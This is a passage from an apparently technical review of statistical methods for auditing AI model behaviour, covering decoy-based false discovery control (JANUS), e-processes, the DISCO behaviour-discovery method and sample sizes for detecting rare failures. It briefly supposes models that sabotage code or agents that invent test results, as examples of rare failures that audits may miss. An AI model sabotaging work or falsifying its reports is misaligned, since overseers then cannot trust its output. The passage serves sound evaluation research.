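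The estimate can rise and then fall as the cut-off gets lower, so Step 5 may keep a property even though the estimate at that property's own gap is above 0.10. Similarly, BH can report a p-value that is above that p-value's own limit. An earlier version of the JANUS code used the estimate at each property's own gap to decide whether to keep it. Correcting this changed some of the simulation results but none of the findings from the paper's three audits.

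### Decoys in proteomics

The idea of a decoy comes from proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. A mass spectrometer breaks up peptides, which are short pieces of protein, and records a spectrum for each. Software looks for the best-matching peptide in a database, but many matches are wrong. In target-decoy search, researchers add a reversed or shuffled copy of each real sequence to the database. The sample can't contain these decoys, so every match to one is an error, and researchers use the number of decoy matches to estimate how many matches to real sequences are wrong. According to *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?* (2022), Elias and Gygi developed this approach before any statistical theory supported it.

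*Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection* (2019) describes the common version, in which the software compares the best real match for each spectrum with the best decoy match and keeps the higher-scoring one. If 1,000 real matches and ten decoys are kept with scores above a cut-off, the estimated share of wrong matches is 1%. JANUS is closer to the variant in *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics*, which searches the real and decoy databases separately and compares the numbers of matches above the cut-off.

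He, Fu and colleagues (2015) supplied the missing theory for the competitive version in *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy*. They assume that each wrong match is equally likely to involve a real sequence or a decoy, independently of other wrong matches. The estimate is then cautious on average at any cut-off fixed in advance. But this guarantee fails when researchers choose the cut-off by looking at the estimates, as they usually do.

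Their counterexample is a search of the wrong database, so every match is an error. The best-scoring match has a 50% chance of being to a "real" sequence. If it is, the estimated FDR at that score is 0/1, or zero, and the software reports at least that match. The true FDR is therefore at least 50%, even if the researcher asked for 1%.

Adding one to the number of decoys solves the problem. Each wrong match is equally likely to be to a real sequence or a decoy, so on average fewer than one wrong match to a real sequence ranks above the first decoy. More generally, a list with D decoys contains, on average, roughly D + 1 or fewer wrong matches to real sequences. He and colleagues prove that this correction keeps the FDR within its limit.

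JANUS omits the correction because its lists of properties are short. At a level of 0.10, the corrected estimate would require at least ten properties to reach the cut-off, even if no decoy did. One of the three audits tested only seven properties, so with the correction it could not have reported any. Without the correction, however, the comparison with decoys has no proven limit on the FDR, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge.

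The proof by He and colleagues also applies only to lists that count each peptide once. The same peptide often produces several similar spectra, which can all match the same wrong sequence. Researchers therefore keep only the best match for each peptide. Ten runs of one task create a similar problem for an evaluator.

Even a well-established decoy method can fail. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested software with entrapment, which adds sequences known to be absent from the sample and hides their identity from the software. None of three popular tools for one type of mass spectrometry consistently kept the FDR within its limit. Many developers had missed such problems because they used the wrong formula to check their own tools. Wen and colleagues surveyed 17 published checks and found that only three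 supported the conclusions drawn from them.

An evaluator could run the same kind of check on a whole search pipeline. Suppose she adds 200 meaningless properties, such as whether a transcript's identification number is even, to 200 real candidates. The pipeline reports 20 findings, three of which are meaningless. If real and meaningless properties are equally likely to be reported by chance, about three of the other 17 are probably false too, so the estimated FDP is 6/20, or 30%. Counting only the three known errors would give a lower bound of 15%. Wen and colleagues found that several developers had used this lower bound as evidence that their tools worked.

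### Knockoffs and shuffled copies

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, developed a related method for regression with many candidate variables. For each variable, they construct a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same correlations with the other variables. The analyst fits one model to the originals and knockoffs together and records which member of each pair enters first. An irrelevant original is equally likely to enter before or after its knockoff, so the number of knockoffs that enter first estimates the number of false findings. With the same "plus one" correction, the FDR stays within its limit if the outcome follows a linear model with normal noise.

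Barber and Candès also tested shuffled copies in place of knockoffs, using 300 simulated observations of 100 correlated variables, 30 of which affected the outcome. With a target FDR of 20%, the knockoffs produced an FDR of 12.3% and the shuffled copies 45.6%. The 70 irrelevant variables were correlated with the 30 relevant ones, so they seemed to affect the outcome. Shuffling removed this correlation from the copies, so the irrelevant variables looked better than chance when compared with them.

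This result doesn't mean that almost half of JANUS's findings are false, because knockoffs and JANUS test different things. Knockoffs test whether a variable helps predict the outcome once the model accounts for all the others, while JANUS tests whether errors are more common when a property is present. If long inputs cause errors and also tend to contain tables, then "contains a table" is associated with errors, and JANUS may correctly report it. But a developer who redesigns table handling because of that finding may not fix any of the errors.

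Shuffling properties one at a time also breaks up the overlap between them. Because real properties overlap, a chance pattern in the discovery set can make several of them look important at once. The decoys don't overlap in the same way, so their counts don't measure how often such groups of false findings occur. Repantis and colleagues suggest shuffling related properties together when the correlations matter.

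Repeated runs cause a more serious error. Suppose an analyst applies JANUS to 200 tasks with ten runs each, and the design effect is 3.7. A real property such as "long input" belongs to the task, so all ten runs share it, whereas an ordinary decoy's values are shuffled across individual transcripts. The gap of an irrelevant real property then has a standard deviation 1.92 times that of a decoy's gap, so it exceeds 99% of the decoy gaps about 18% of the time instead of 1%. To avoid this, the analyst can shuffle the property among whole tasks and keep each task's runs together when she creates the holdout set.

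### Three audits of one model

Repantis and colleagues used JANUS to audit Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. In the controlled audit, the model had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. The researchers varied five properties of the questions: a long chain of lookups, an indirect query, confusingly similar names, answer rows near the end of the tables, and tables flattened into running text. They deliberately made the long chain difficult, so JANUS should have found it.

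In one example, the model had to look up a project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. It stopped after the first lookup and answered with the vendor's identifier. Many other errors followed the same pattern.

JANUS tested the five properties and five combinations of them on 80 discovery questions, then checked the patterns that passed against 80 holdout questions and confirmed six. The fourth column of the following table uses the paper's error rates for all 160 questions to compare each combination with the other long-chain questions.

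| Confirmed pattern | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Error rate in other long-chain questions | Gap in discovery | Gap in holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65% | 7.5% | – | +0.67 | +0.48 |
| Long chain, indirect query | 72.5% | 24.2% | 57.5% | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Long chain, indirect query, similar names | 70% | 31.4% | 63.3% | +0.44 | +0.34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | 67.5% | +0.27 | +0.42 |
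| Long chain, flattened text | 57.5% | 29.2% | 72.5% | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Answer rows near the end | 22.5% | 50% | – | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The five long-chain patterns share one cause. Long-chain questions with similar names or flattened text had a lower error rate than other long-chain questions, so neither property visibly contributed to the errors. The error rate was 72.5% with an indirect query and 57.5% without one, but with 40 questions in each group, a difference that large could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.16).

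The last row shows fewer errors when the answer rows come near the end. Repantis and colleagues don't conclude that moving answers to the end would help in general, because JANUS confirms associations rather than causes. Natural logs need even more caution, because nobody has varied the properties deliberately and a long input may differ from a short one in topic, difficulty and source.

The other audits used public benchmarks without planted failures. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the model answered 84 of 150 correctly. The researchers tested seven properties, such as the number of reasoning steps and the length of the question. They had to exclude another property, whether the first and last supporting paragraphs were at least two positions apart, because it held for 141 of the 150 questions. LongBench v2 contains multiple-choice questions about long documents.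 The researchers used the 115 questions whose documents were short enough for their setup, and the model answered 56 correctly. They tested 41 properties. JANUS confirmed no pattern in either benchmark.

Repantis and colleagues repeated each analysis with 200 different divisions into discovery and holdout sets to see how much these results depended on the split. The long chain passed every time. The combination of long chain, indirect query and similar names passed only 132 times, and the late answer rows passed 144 times. No pattern was confirmed for MuSiQue in 197 of the 200 splits, or for LongBench v2 in 194. All the splits reuse the same answers, but they show that the empty lists weren't due to one unusual split.

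### Comparison with SliceLine and exact tests

SliceLine, the slice-search tool that examines combinations of properties, gave very different results on the same benchmarks. Its top slices had error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall. A developer could easily conclude that a slice with a 93% error rate is a major weakness.

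Chance can produce many such slices. If 40 unrelated properties each held for half of the 115 LongBench questions, there would be 79,040 ways to require three of them to be present or absent, and a typical slice would contain about 14 questions. If none of the properties were related to errors, a slice of 14 would have at least 13 errors only about once in 1,500 cases, but the search would still find about 50 such slices on average. SliceLine's results are useful as candidates, which is how Repantis and colleagues treat them.

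Repantis and colleagues also compared JANUS with exact permutation tests followed by BH at 0.10. These tests don't need random decoys because a standard formula counts the possible reassignments of each property. The two methods selected the same patterns in all three audits.

The exact tests also produced fewer false alarms when Repantis and colleagues simulated the LongBench audit 50,000 times with no real pattern present. JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the simulations, compared with 1.4% for BH. Using more decoys lowered JANUS's rate.

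A rough calculation shows why. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, each decoy counts as 0.41 of a false finding, so a property can pass on its own only if its gap is larger than every decoy's. If the properties are unrelated to the errors and to each other, a real property has the largest of the 141 gaps 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. The estimated FDP is then zero, as in He and colleagues' counterexample. With 1,000 decoys, each counts as only 0.041 of a false finding, and a false property passes about 11% of the time.

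The holdout check then removes most of these false patterns, but it is a weak test by itself. On 60 questions with an error rate near 50%, an irrelevant property shows a gap of at least ten points in the required direction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying 29% by a quarter gives about 7%, close to the simulated rate.

Decoys offer little advantage over exact tests with BH for yes/no properties on independent examples. They are more useful when the search is too complicated to test each candidate. If a program combines properties, discards most of the combinations and reports the best, the analyst can run the whole search on shuffled error labels to see how good its best false finding looks.

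### What small audits miss

The empty lists from MuSiQue and LongBench v2 are weak evidence against moderate weaknesses. In Repantis and colleagues' simulations, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 5 to 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of runs. It reached 80% power only when the gap was about 36 to 47 points, depending on the settings. A property that raised the error rate from 40% to 60% would matter greatly to a developer, but an audit of this size would usually miss it.

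The discovery step causes most of the misses. With 55 discovery questions split evenly by a property, the standard error of the gap is about 13 points. The largest of 100 decoy gaps is typically about 36 points, so a real property's observed gap must exceed that. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be around 46 points.

In a larger audit, the obstacle becomes the ten-point minimum gap on the holdout set. Suppose a property holds for half of the examples and the error rate among the rest is 40%. Under Repantis and colleagues' planning formula, a true gap of 20 points needs about 70 holdout examples to pass this check 80% of the time. A gap of 15 points needs about 280, and a gap of 12 points needs about 1,700. A true gap of exactly ten points passes about half the time however large the holdout set is, and a smaller gap becomes less likely to pass as the set grows. The analyst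 should therefore set the minimum at the smallest gap she would want to report.

### How selection exaggerates a gap

A high cut-off also makes the patterns that pass it look stronger than they are. Repantis and colleagues demonstrated this on LongBench v2 with a simpler version of JANUS. Of the 34 properties they tested, 20 had a gap of at least ten points in the discovery set. If none of the properties mattered, about 15 would be expected to have such a gap by chance, even if every property divided the questions evenly.

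The researchers then required the gap to exceed 95% of the decoy gaps, which set the cut-off at 32 points. One property passed, with the model's error rate 36 points lower on questions that had it. This was not strong evidence, since one or two of 34 irrelevant properties would pass a 95% cut-off by chance. On the holdout set the gap shrank to 5 points, so JANUS rejected the property.

The exaggeration also affects real patterns. Suppose a property has a true gap of ten points and a standard error of 13. Its observed gap will pass a cut-off of 32 points only about 5% of the time, and will average about 38 points when it does, so analysts who report it from the discovery set will make it look almost four times as large as it is. Large effects are exaggerated less. In the controlled audit, the long-chain gap fell from 67 to 48 points, while the gap for long chains with similar names rose from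 27 to 42.

However, a small holdout gap doesn't prove that the property is irrelevant. With 58 holdout questions, the 95% interval around a gap of −0.05 extends at least 26 percentage points in each direction, so it includes both no effect and a 30-point reduction in errors.

### Sample sizes for rare failures

JANUS's ten-point minimum excludes the rare failures that most concern safety researchers. If one model sabotages code in 1.5% of transcripts and another in 0.5%, the first rate is three times the second, but the gap is only one percentage point. Repantis and colleagues suggest using a ratio instead of a difference when errors are rare. The finding would then pass, but the analyst would still need enough transcripts to detect it.

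For two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of independent transcripts from each model is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here, a depends on the significance level and b on the power. For 80% power, b is 0.84. For a two-sided test, a is 1.96 at a level of 0.05 and 3.29 at a level of 0.001. The 0.001 level is realistic for a wide search because it is the BH threshold for the second-smallest of 200 p-values at an FDR of 0.10.

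| Failure rates | Transcripts per model at 0.05 | Transcripts per model at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 1% | 280 | 610 |
| 1.5% and 0.5% | 1,550 | 3,400 |
| 1.5% and 1% | 7,700 | 16,900 |
| 0.15% and 0.05% | 15,700 | 34,100 |

A wide search requires a stricter significance level, but moving from 0.05 for a single planned test to 0.001 only about doubles the number of transcripts needed. Rarity has a much larger effect. Detecting the same threefold difference takes ten times as many transcripts when both rates are ten times lower.

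With 2,000 independent transcripts from each model, a test comparing failure rates of 1.5% and 0.5% has about 89% power at the 0.05 level but only 46% at 0.001. If the analyst sets half of each log aside and tests on the remaining 1,000 transcripts, power at 0.05 falls to 61%. Repeated runs increase the sample needed for 80% power at 0.05 from 1,550 transcripts per model to about 5,700, assuming a design effect of 3.7 and no pairing between the models.

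Finding a rare failure within a slice is harder still. Suppose the failure rate is 1.5% in a slice and 0.5% elsewhere. If the slice contains half of the log, the analyst needs about 3,100 independent transcripts in total at the 0.05 level. If it contains a tenth, she needs about 12,000, because so few transcripts belong to it. She can reduce this number by running more tasks from the slice.

Comparing a model's failure rate with a fixed tolerance takes fewer transcripts than comparing two models, because only one of the rates is uncertain. A one-sided test at 0.05 needs roughly 600 independent transcripts to show that a true rate of 1.5% exceeds a tolerance of 0.5%, again with 80% power. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore do better to agree on a tolerance than to run a second model.

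### When no failure appears

If an analyst checks n independent transcripts and finds no case of a failure, she can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. At a rate of p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. For 2,000 transcripts, the upper limit is about 0.15%. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 transcripts without a failure.

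The 3/n rule overstates the upper limit on the failure rate for very small samples, where the analyst should solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p instead. For eight examples, the rule gives 37.5% and the exact limit is 31%. Both are far too high to support a claim that the model is safe on that slice.

Repeated runs of the same task again provide less evidence than the same number of independent transcripts, and an analyst who has seen no failures can't estimate how strongly failures would cluster by task. In the worst case, each task either always fails or never does, so ten runs provide no more information than one. The cautious limit for 200 tasks with ten runs each is therefore 3/200, or 1.5%, which is ten times the limit for 2,000 independent transcripts. If the judge catches only half of the real failures, the limit doubles to 3%.

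These limits apply only to failures that someone has looked for. If nobody checks whether an agent invents test results, the log can contain 31 reports with invented results while every test the analyst runs finds nothing. JANUS has the same restriction because it can't confirm a property that isn't on its list. In the controlled audit, the researchers put "long chain" on the list because they had built the difficulty themselves.

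## Tests with new queries to the model

An analyst who still has access to the model can collect new evidence instead of dividing a stored log into smaller and smaller parts. Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, formally define this kind of search, which they call behaviour discovery. A behaviour discovery algorithm takes a model, a query budget and a family of null hypotheses. It sends the model at most B queries, where B is the budget, and returns the null hypotheses it rejects, each of which counts as a discovery. For example, one null hypothesis might be that at least 40% of the cats the model draws in kitchens are orange. The definition treats the model as a black box that turns inputs into outputs with some randomness, so the analyst doesn't need its weights.

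With new queries, an analyst avoids the problem of testing a pattern on the transcripts that suggested it, because the new outputs didn't exist when she wrote the hypothesis. If 30 outputs suggest a better wording of the hypothesis, she can test the new wording on 30 more. She still has to correct for the number of hypotheses she tests.

### Searching first and testing afterwards

The simplest approach adds a statistical test to an existing search method. Half of the query budget goes to the search, in which a language model queries the target and proposes candidates, up to a maximum K̄ that the analyst sets in advance. The other half goes to new queries for testing, divided equally among the candidates. With a budget of 900 queries, the search uses 450, and if it proposes 15 candidates, each gets 30 new queries. The analyst calculates a p-value for each candidate, converts it to an e-value,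 and runs e-BH with K̄ as the number of candidates.

e-BH suits this task because one agent proposes all the candidates and many of them overlap, so nobody knows how the tests depend on one another. But as noted earlier, the wrapper loses 36% of the true discoveries on average. The loss varies widely between search methods. On text tasks, a method that adapts its queries to earlier answers lost 17%, while one that spread its queries evenly over fixed categories lost 75%.

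The wrapper leaves only half of the search budget for searching and tests every candidate with the same number of queries, even if the first ten make it look hopeless. It also budgets for K̄ candidates when the search proposes fewer. A method that tests in rounds can drop weak candidates early, but it needs a measure of evidence that stays valid when the analyst decides after each round whether to continue.

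### Evidence that builds up over rounds

An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, no matter when the analyst decides to stop. Analysts usually build one by starting at 1 and multiplying by a new e-value after each round. Each new e-value must average at most 1 given the earlier rounds. P-values don't combine this way because their guarantee can fail once the analyst takes earlier rounds into account (*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, 2026).

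Suppose κ = 0.5 and a first round of queries gives a p-value of 0.001. The calibrator turns this into 0.5/√0.001, or 15.8. A second round gives 0.01, which becomes 5, so the e-process is 15.8 × 5 = 79. If the second p-value had been 0.6, the e-process would have fallen to about 10.

If the null hypothesis is true, the e-process has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching 50. If the analyst plans to stop as soon as it reaches 50, its expected value when she stops is still at most 1. That average would exceed 1 if more than 1 in 50 attempts reached 50. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it means she can check the evidence as often as she likes.

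Checking an ordinary test repeatedly can raise its false positive rate above the chosen level. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 series of 200 fair coin flips and tested at a level of 0.05 whether the coin was fair. A standard test applied at five points in each series wrongly rejected fairness in 16.5% of the series, compared with 3.1% for an e-process checked throughout.

The size of each bet can also depend on earlier results. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes to certify which answer a model gives most often when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. A second model scores the answers, and its scores influence the bets. If the scoring is poor, the test may lose power but remains valid.

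### How DISCO works

Madras and colleagues built their own method, DISCO, around e-processes. In their experiments it works as follows:

1. A selector, which is a language model, proposes a new hypothesis or returns to one already under test.
2. When a hypothesis is new, an agent fixes its statistical test, baseline rate and direction. These stay the same in later rounds.
3. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of 20 to 50 queries. It sees the hypothesis and the earlier queries for it, but none of the answers.
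4. The target model answers, a program or a judge labels the answers, and the agent calculates a p-value and updates the e-process.
5. DISCO freezes the hypothesis, so that it gets no more queries, once its e-process reaches a ceiling of 50 or it has had three rounds. It also drops any hypothesis whose e-process falls below 0.99.
6. When the budget runs out, DISCO runs e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

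The last step is the main source of extra power. Suppose the budget allows 30 hypotheses, but DISCO returns to promising ones and tests only 12, two of which finish with e-processes of 79. Ignoring boosting and a small adjustment described below, e-BH at a level of 0.10 can report two findings only if each has an e-process of at least 150 when K = 30, or 60 when K = 12. It therefore reports both findings with K = 12 and nothing with K = 30.

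Using the actual number of candidates tested is unsafe if that number depends on the evidence. Suppose no candidate is real, and an analyst tests them one at a time until e-BH would report something for the number tested so far. The first candidate needs an e-value of 10, the second 20, the third 30, and so on. An e-value that averages 1 can reach 10 up to 10% of the time and 20 up to 5% of the time. After five candidates, the chance of a false finding can be as high as 21%, about twice the intended 10%.

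DISCO's selector therefore receives only the bin each e-process is in: below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or 50 and above. It never receives the model's answers, and DISCO clears the selector's context before every round. The selector can't distinguish a false candidate that happens to reach 40 from one at 2, so the exact value can't influence how many other hypotheses it tests.

### The limit on false findings

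For the simplest version, in which the selector learns only whether a hypothesis has reached the ceiling, the guarantee is

FDR ≤ αE_A + K̄P_H.

Here α is the level at which DISCO runs e-BH, and K̄ is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. P_H is the probability that a false candidate reaches the ceiling within the permitted number of rounds. E_A is the average e-process value of a false candidate that has stayed below the ceiling, at the round where this average is largest. The analyst can estimate P_H and E_A by simulating many false candidates.

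The proof has two cases. In one, at least one false candidate reaches the ceiling, and the false discovery proportion (FDP) could be as high as 1. This case has probability at most K̄P_H, which gives the second term.

If no false candidate reaches the ceiling, e-BH keeps the FDP at or below α/K times the sum of the false candidates' e-values. The usual proof of e-BH fails here because K is random and might be related to a false candidate's e-value. But given the bins a false candidate has passed through, its exact e-value is independent of everything that happened to the other hypotheses, including how many there were. Each false candidate therefore adds at most αE_A/K on average, and summing over at most K of them gives the first term.

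The guarantee relies on four assumptions:

1. The analyst fixes the ceiling and the maximum number of rounds in advance, and DISCO never returns to a frozen hypothesis.
2. The selector learns about the model's answers only through the bins.
3. The p-values of false candidates are valid and follow a known distribution, usually an even spread between 0 and 1.
4. Once the input is fixed, the output doesn't depend on earlier queries or answers.

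The third assumption is often only approximately true. If the null hypothesis is "at most 20%" and the true rate is 5%, most p-values lie near 1. This departure does little harm, because larger p-values make a false candidate less likely to reach the ceiling, and E_A can't exceed 1. If the analyst knows only that the p-values are valid, the limit that Madras and colleagues prove is α + K̄/ceiling. With 30 hypotheses and a ceiling of 50, the second term alone is 0.6.

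The settings also matter when all four assumptions hold. With α = 0.05, 30 hypotheses, κ = 0.2, a ceiling of 50 and three rounds, E_A is 0.75 and P_H is 0.0026, so the limit is 0.0375 + 0.078, or about 0.12. This limit is too cautious because a budget of 30 rounds can't give 30 hypotheses three rounds each. Taking the budget into account lowers the limit to 0.068. With κ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 200, the simple formula already gives 0.052. Showing the selector three bins instead of two can raise E_A sharply, because the limit must then use the average for the highest bin below the ceiling. In one example, E_A rises to 5.3 and the limit to 0.28.

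The experiments used a different limit, calculated after each run from the number of hypotheses tested and the number of rounds each one received. This limit keeps the FDR at or below 0.10 as long as no false candidate has reached the ceiling. The chance that a false candidate had reached it was at most 4.1% on average in the text tasks and 2.3% in the image tasks. Adding these chances to 0.10 gives overall FDR limits of about 0.14 and 0.12.

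### Five tasks

Madras and colleagues first tested DISCO on artificial data, where they knew which patterns were real. DISCO kept the FDR below the target at all four levels tested, from 0.01 to 0.20, and found more of the real patterns than its closest rival, BUW-EBH. BUW-EBH also tests in rounds and uses e-BH, but it fixes K in advance at the largest number the budget allows, which allows its selector to see exact e-values and summaries of the answers.

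They then ran five searches on real models:

| Task | Behaviour measured | Baseline rate | Query budget | Queries per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | English recipe is shorter than the French one | 10% | 900 | 30 |
| Hedging | Answer to a disputed question has no hedging words | 33% | 600 | 20 |
| Cats | Cat is orange when the prompt names no colour | 20% (suggested) | 400 | 20 |
| Handedness | Person uses the left hand | 10% (suggested) | 400 | 20 |
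| Symmetry | Model correctly completes a half-erased pattern | 90% | 400 | 50 |

The agent looks for conditions where the rate differs from the baseline, or for a difference between two kinds of prompt. In one verified finding, prompts for gentle or patient cats produce more orange cats than prompts for angry cats. In another, the model often fails to complete a snowflake pattern on a white background.

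The comparison included five search methods without statistical tests, and Madras and colleagues ran each with and without the e-BH wrapper. In self-report, the target describes its own behaviour. Uniform probing spreads queries evenly over fixed categories, while repeated-sample probing sends each query several times but covers fewer categories. In adaptive red teaming, an agent writes new edge cases after seeing the answers to the last batch. An investigator agent also keeps a log of every query and answer.

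They also tried a simpler rule that reports any hypothesis whose e-process exceeds 10. By Ville's inequality, each false hypothesis has at most a 10% chance of passing, but the rule doesn't limit the FDR.

The following table gives the estimated FDR at a target of 0.10 and the average number of findings per run that passed a later check.

| Method | FDR, text | Verified, text | FDR, images | Verified, images |
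|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 | 2.2 | 0.59 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 3.1 | 0.51 | 3.7 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| Self-report with e-BH | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| Adaptive red teaming with e-BH | 0.00 | 2.6 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
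| BUW-EBH | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.00 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 6.9 |
| Simple rule (e-process above 10) | 0.01 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

DISCO verified over 60% more findings than BUW-EBH with the same number of queries. Its estimated FDR was far below 0.10, so most of its findings probably had strong evidence. Lowering the target FDR to 0.025 reduced the verified findings only slightly, from 7.1 to 6.6 on text and from 6.9 to 6.7 on images.

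### Results that count against DISCO

The simple rule did about as well as DISCO, though it doesn't guarantee control of the FDR. It verified slightly more findings on text and slightly fewer on images, and the 95% intervals overlap in both cases. It works well when the agent proposes mostly real behaviours, but on the artificial data, where real patterns were rare, its FDR exceeded the target. An analyst doesn't know in advance whether most of the proposed behaviours are real, which is a good reason to prefer a method with a guarantee.

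DISCO's averages also combine two versions. The selector receives only the three bins in the first version, and exact e-values and summaries of the answers in the second. The second version's guarantee uses the observed e-values directly, which is allowed, but one false candidate just below the ceiling can make the limit too loose to be useful. On text, the binned version verified 8.9 findings and the other 5.3, with most of the gap coming from the hedging task. On images, they verified 7.0 and 6.8. Hiding the answers from the selector therefore didn't hurt the search here, though it might in a task where the answers contain better clues.

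DISCO had no lead on the symmetry task, where it verified 1.05 findings per run, compared with 1.00 for BUW-EBH and 1.25 for the investigator agent with e-BH. The budget allowed only eight rounds, and Madras and colleagues suggest that the agent's intuitions about image symmetry were of little use. DISCO's lead on the word-count search also depended on the agent. With GPT-4o, DISCO verified 3.1 findings and repeated-sample probing with e-BH verified 3.2. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, DISCO verified 7.7 and the best wrapped method verified 3.0.

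Some wrapped methods exceeded the target FDR of 0.10, most clearly on the handedness task, where four of the five had an estimated FDR between 0.17 and 0.29. The theory of e-BH assumes that the analyst tests the same claim she reports, so these results don't refute it. Madras and colleagues suspect that the prompts for these methods allowed vaguer hypotheses. If a hypothesis doesn't specify the prompts it covers, one set of queries can support it and another can contradict it.

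None of the tasks concerns a harmful behaviour, and their baseline rates are between 10% and 90%. In the word-count setup, each hypothesis is tested with at most 90 queries. A false test report that occurs in 1.5% of runs would not appear in about a quarter of 90-query tests. Searching for rare failures would take far larger batches, and one agent run can cost much more than generating one recipe.

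### Replication as a measure of truth

Nobody has a complete list of Gemini's real behaviours, so Madras and colleagues used replication to estimate which findings were true. For each finding, they gave a new agent the hypothesis without the supporting evidence and told the agent to try to disprove it. The agent generated 100 new queries and ran a statistical test. A p-value of 0.05 or less counted as verification.

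This check caught some plausible but incorrect claims. For example, an investigator agent claimed that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 correctly completed fewer than 90% of half-masked Chinese characters, but in the new sample it correctly completed 95 out of 100.

A real finding can fail the check. If the baseline is 10% and the true rate is 15%, the verifier requires at least 16 cases in 100 queries, which happens only about 43% of the time. Up to 5% of false findings also pass by chance.

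To estimate the FDR, Madras and colleagues therefore relied mainly on Storey's estimator, which doubles the share of findings whose new p-values exceed 0.5. The estimator is unreliable for short lists and overestimates the FDR when true rates lie far on the wrong side of the baseline. For self-report on the hedging task, the Storey estimate was 1.00, although 19% of the findings passed the check. The two measures mostly agree on average, and both rank the tested methods far ahead of the untested ones.

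Replication can't reveal an error that both stages share. The verifier used the same agent model as the search and queried the same target, so it may have written the same narrow range of prompts. A judge that misreads certain images would also misread similar images in the new test. Judge errors matter less for counts of words and hedging words, which a program computes. Madras and colleagues also warn that a finding may not hold for prompts written differently.

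The number of verified findings can overstate how many distinct behaviours a search has found. DISCO's instructions discourage trivial variants of a hypothesis, but it counts overlapping behaviours as separate discoveries. It verified 11.7 findings per run on hedging, and some of these may be examples of one broader behaviour.

### Many tests of one hypothesis

DISCO repeats one test on new data, but some hypotheses are too broad for a single test. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that combines different tests of one broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". A language model agent proposes consequences of the hypothesis that can be checked against other data, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis. POPPER multiplies the resulting e-values and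 accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, which is 10 when α is 0.10.

For ZAP70, the first test looked for physical interactions between proteins. Its p-value was 1.0, which halved the e-process to 0.5. A correlation in gene activity gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third test produced no result, and a test of rare genetic variants gave 0.00047. The final e-process was 30.8, high enough to accept the hypothesis. (These figures imply that POPPER counted the failed third test as a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence again.)

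POPPER is valid only if the absence of the main effect implies the absence of each effect it tests, so it asks a model to reject irrelevant tests. To measure false alarms, Huang, Jin and colleagues shuffled the columns of the data to destroy real relationships. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, POPPER accepted false hypotheses 8% to 10% of the time on three benchmarks. Without the relevance check, the rate was 13% on one benchmark and at least 30% on the other two. Replacing e-values with Fisher's test gave rates between 17% and 31%.

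POPPER's guarantee depends on how well the agent does its part. With Claude Haiku 3.5 as the agent, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses on one benchmark. Misinterpreted p-values were the largest category in an analysis of POPPER's failures, at 36%. People judged 77% of a sample of proposed tests strongly relevant, while the checker passed 85%.

POPPER ran these tests on stored datasets, which is valid if a dataset's contents didn't influence the agent's decision to test it. The designer saw only column names and short descriptions. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a judge has read a whole evaluation log and its ideas are then tested on that log.

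Madras and colleagues decided against this approach for behaviour discovery. The claim that at most 20% of a model's cats are orange can be true even if 50% of its cats in kitchens are orange, so a test on kitchens could wrongly reject the claim. POPPER also controls the error for only one hypothesis at a time, and its developers leave FDR control to future work.

### Asking whether any failure mode exists

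An auditor may want to know whether a model has any serious failure mode before deciding how to describe one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the null hypothesis that the model performs acceptably on every group of inputs above a minimum size. The auditor can switch to a different group after each answer and keep the same e-process, because under this null hypothesis no group offers a bet with a positive expected gain.

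Suppose acceptable performance means 90% correct answers, and the auditor bets that the true rate is 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies her e-process by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct one by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Four wrong answers in nine bring it to 23, which is enough to reject the hypothesis of acceptable performance at a level of 0.05. Zhou and colleagues report that their tests sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. A rejection establishes only that some failure mode exists, so if the nine questions came from three groups, the auditor still doesn't know which group is responsible.

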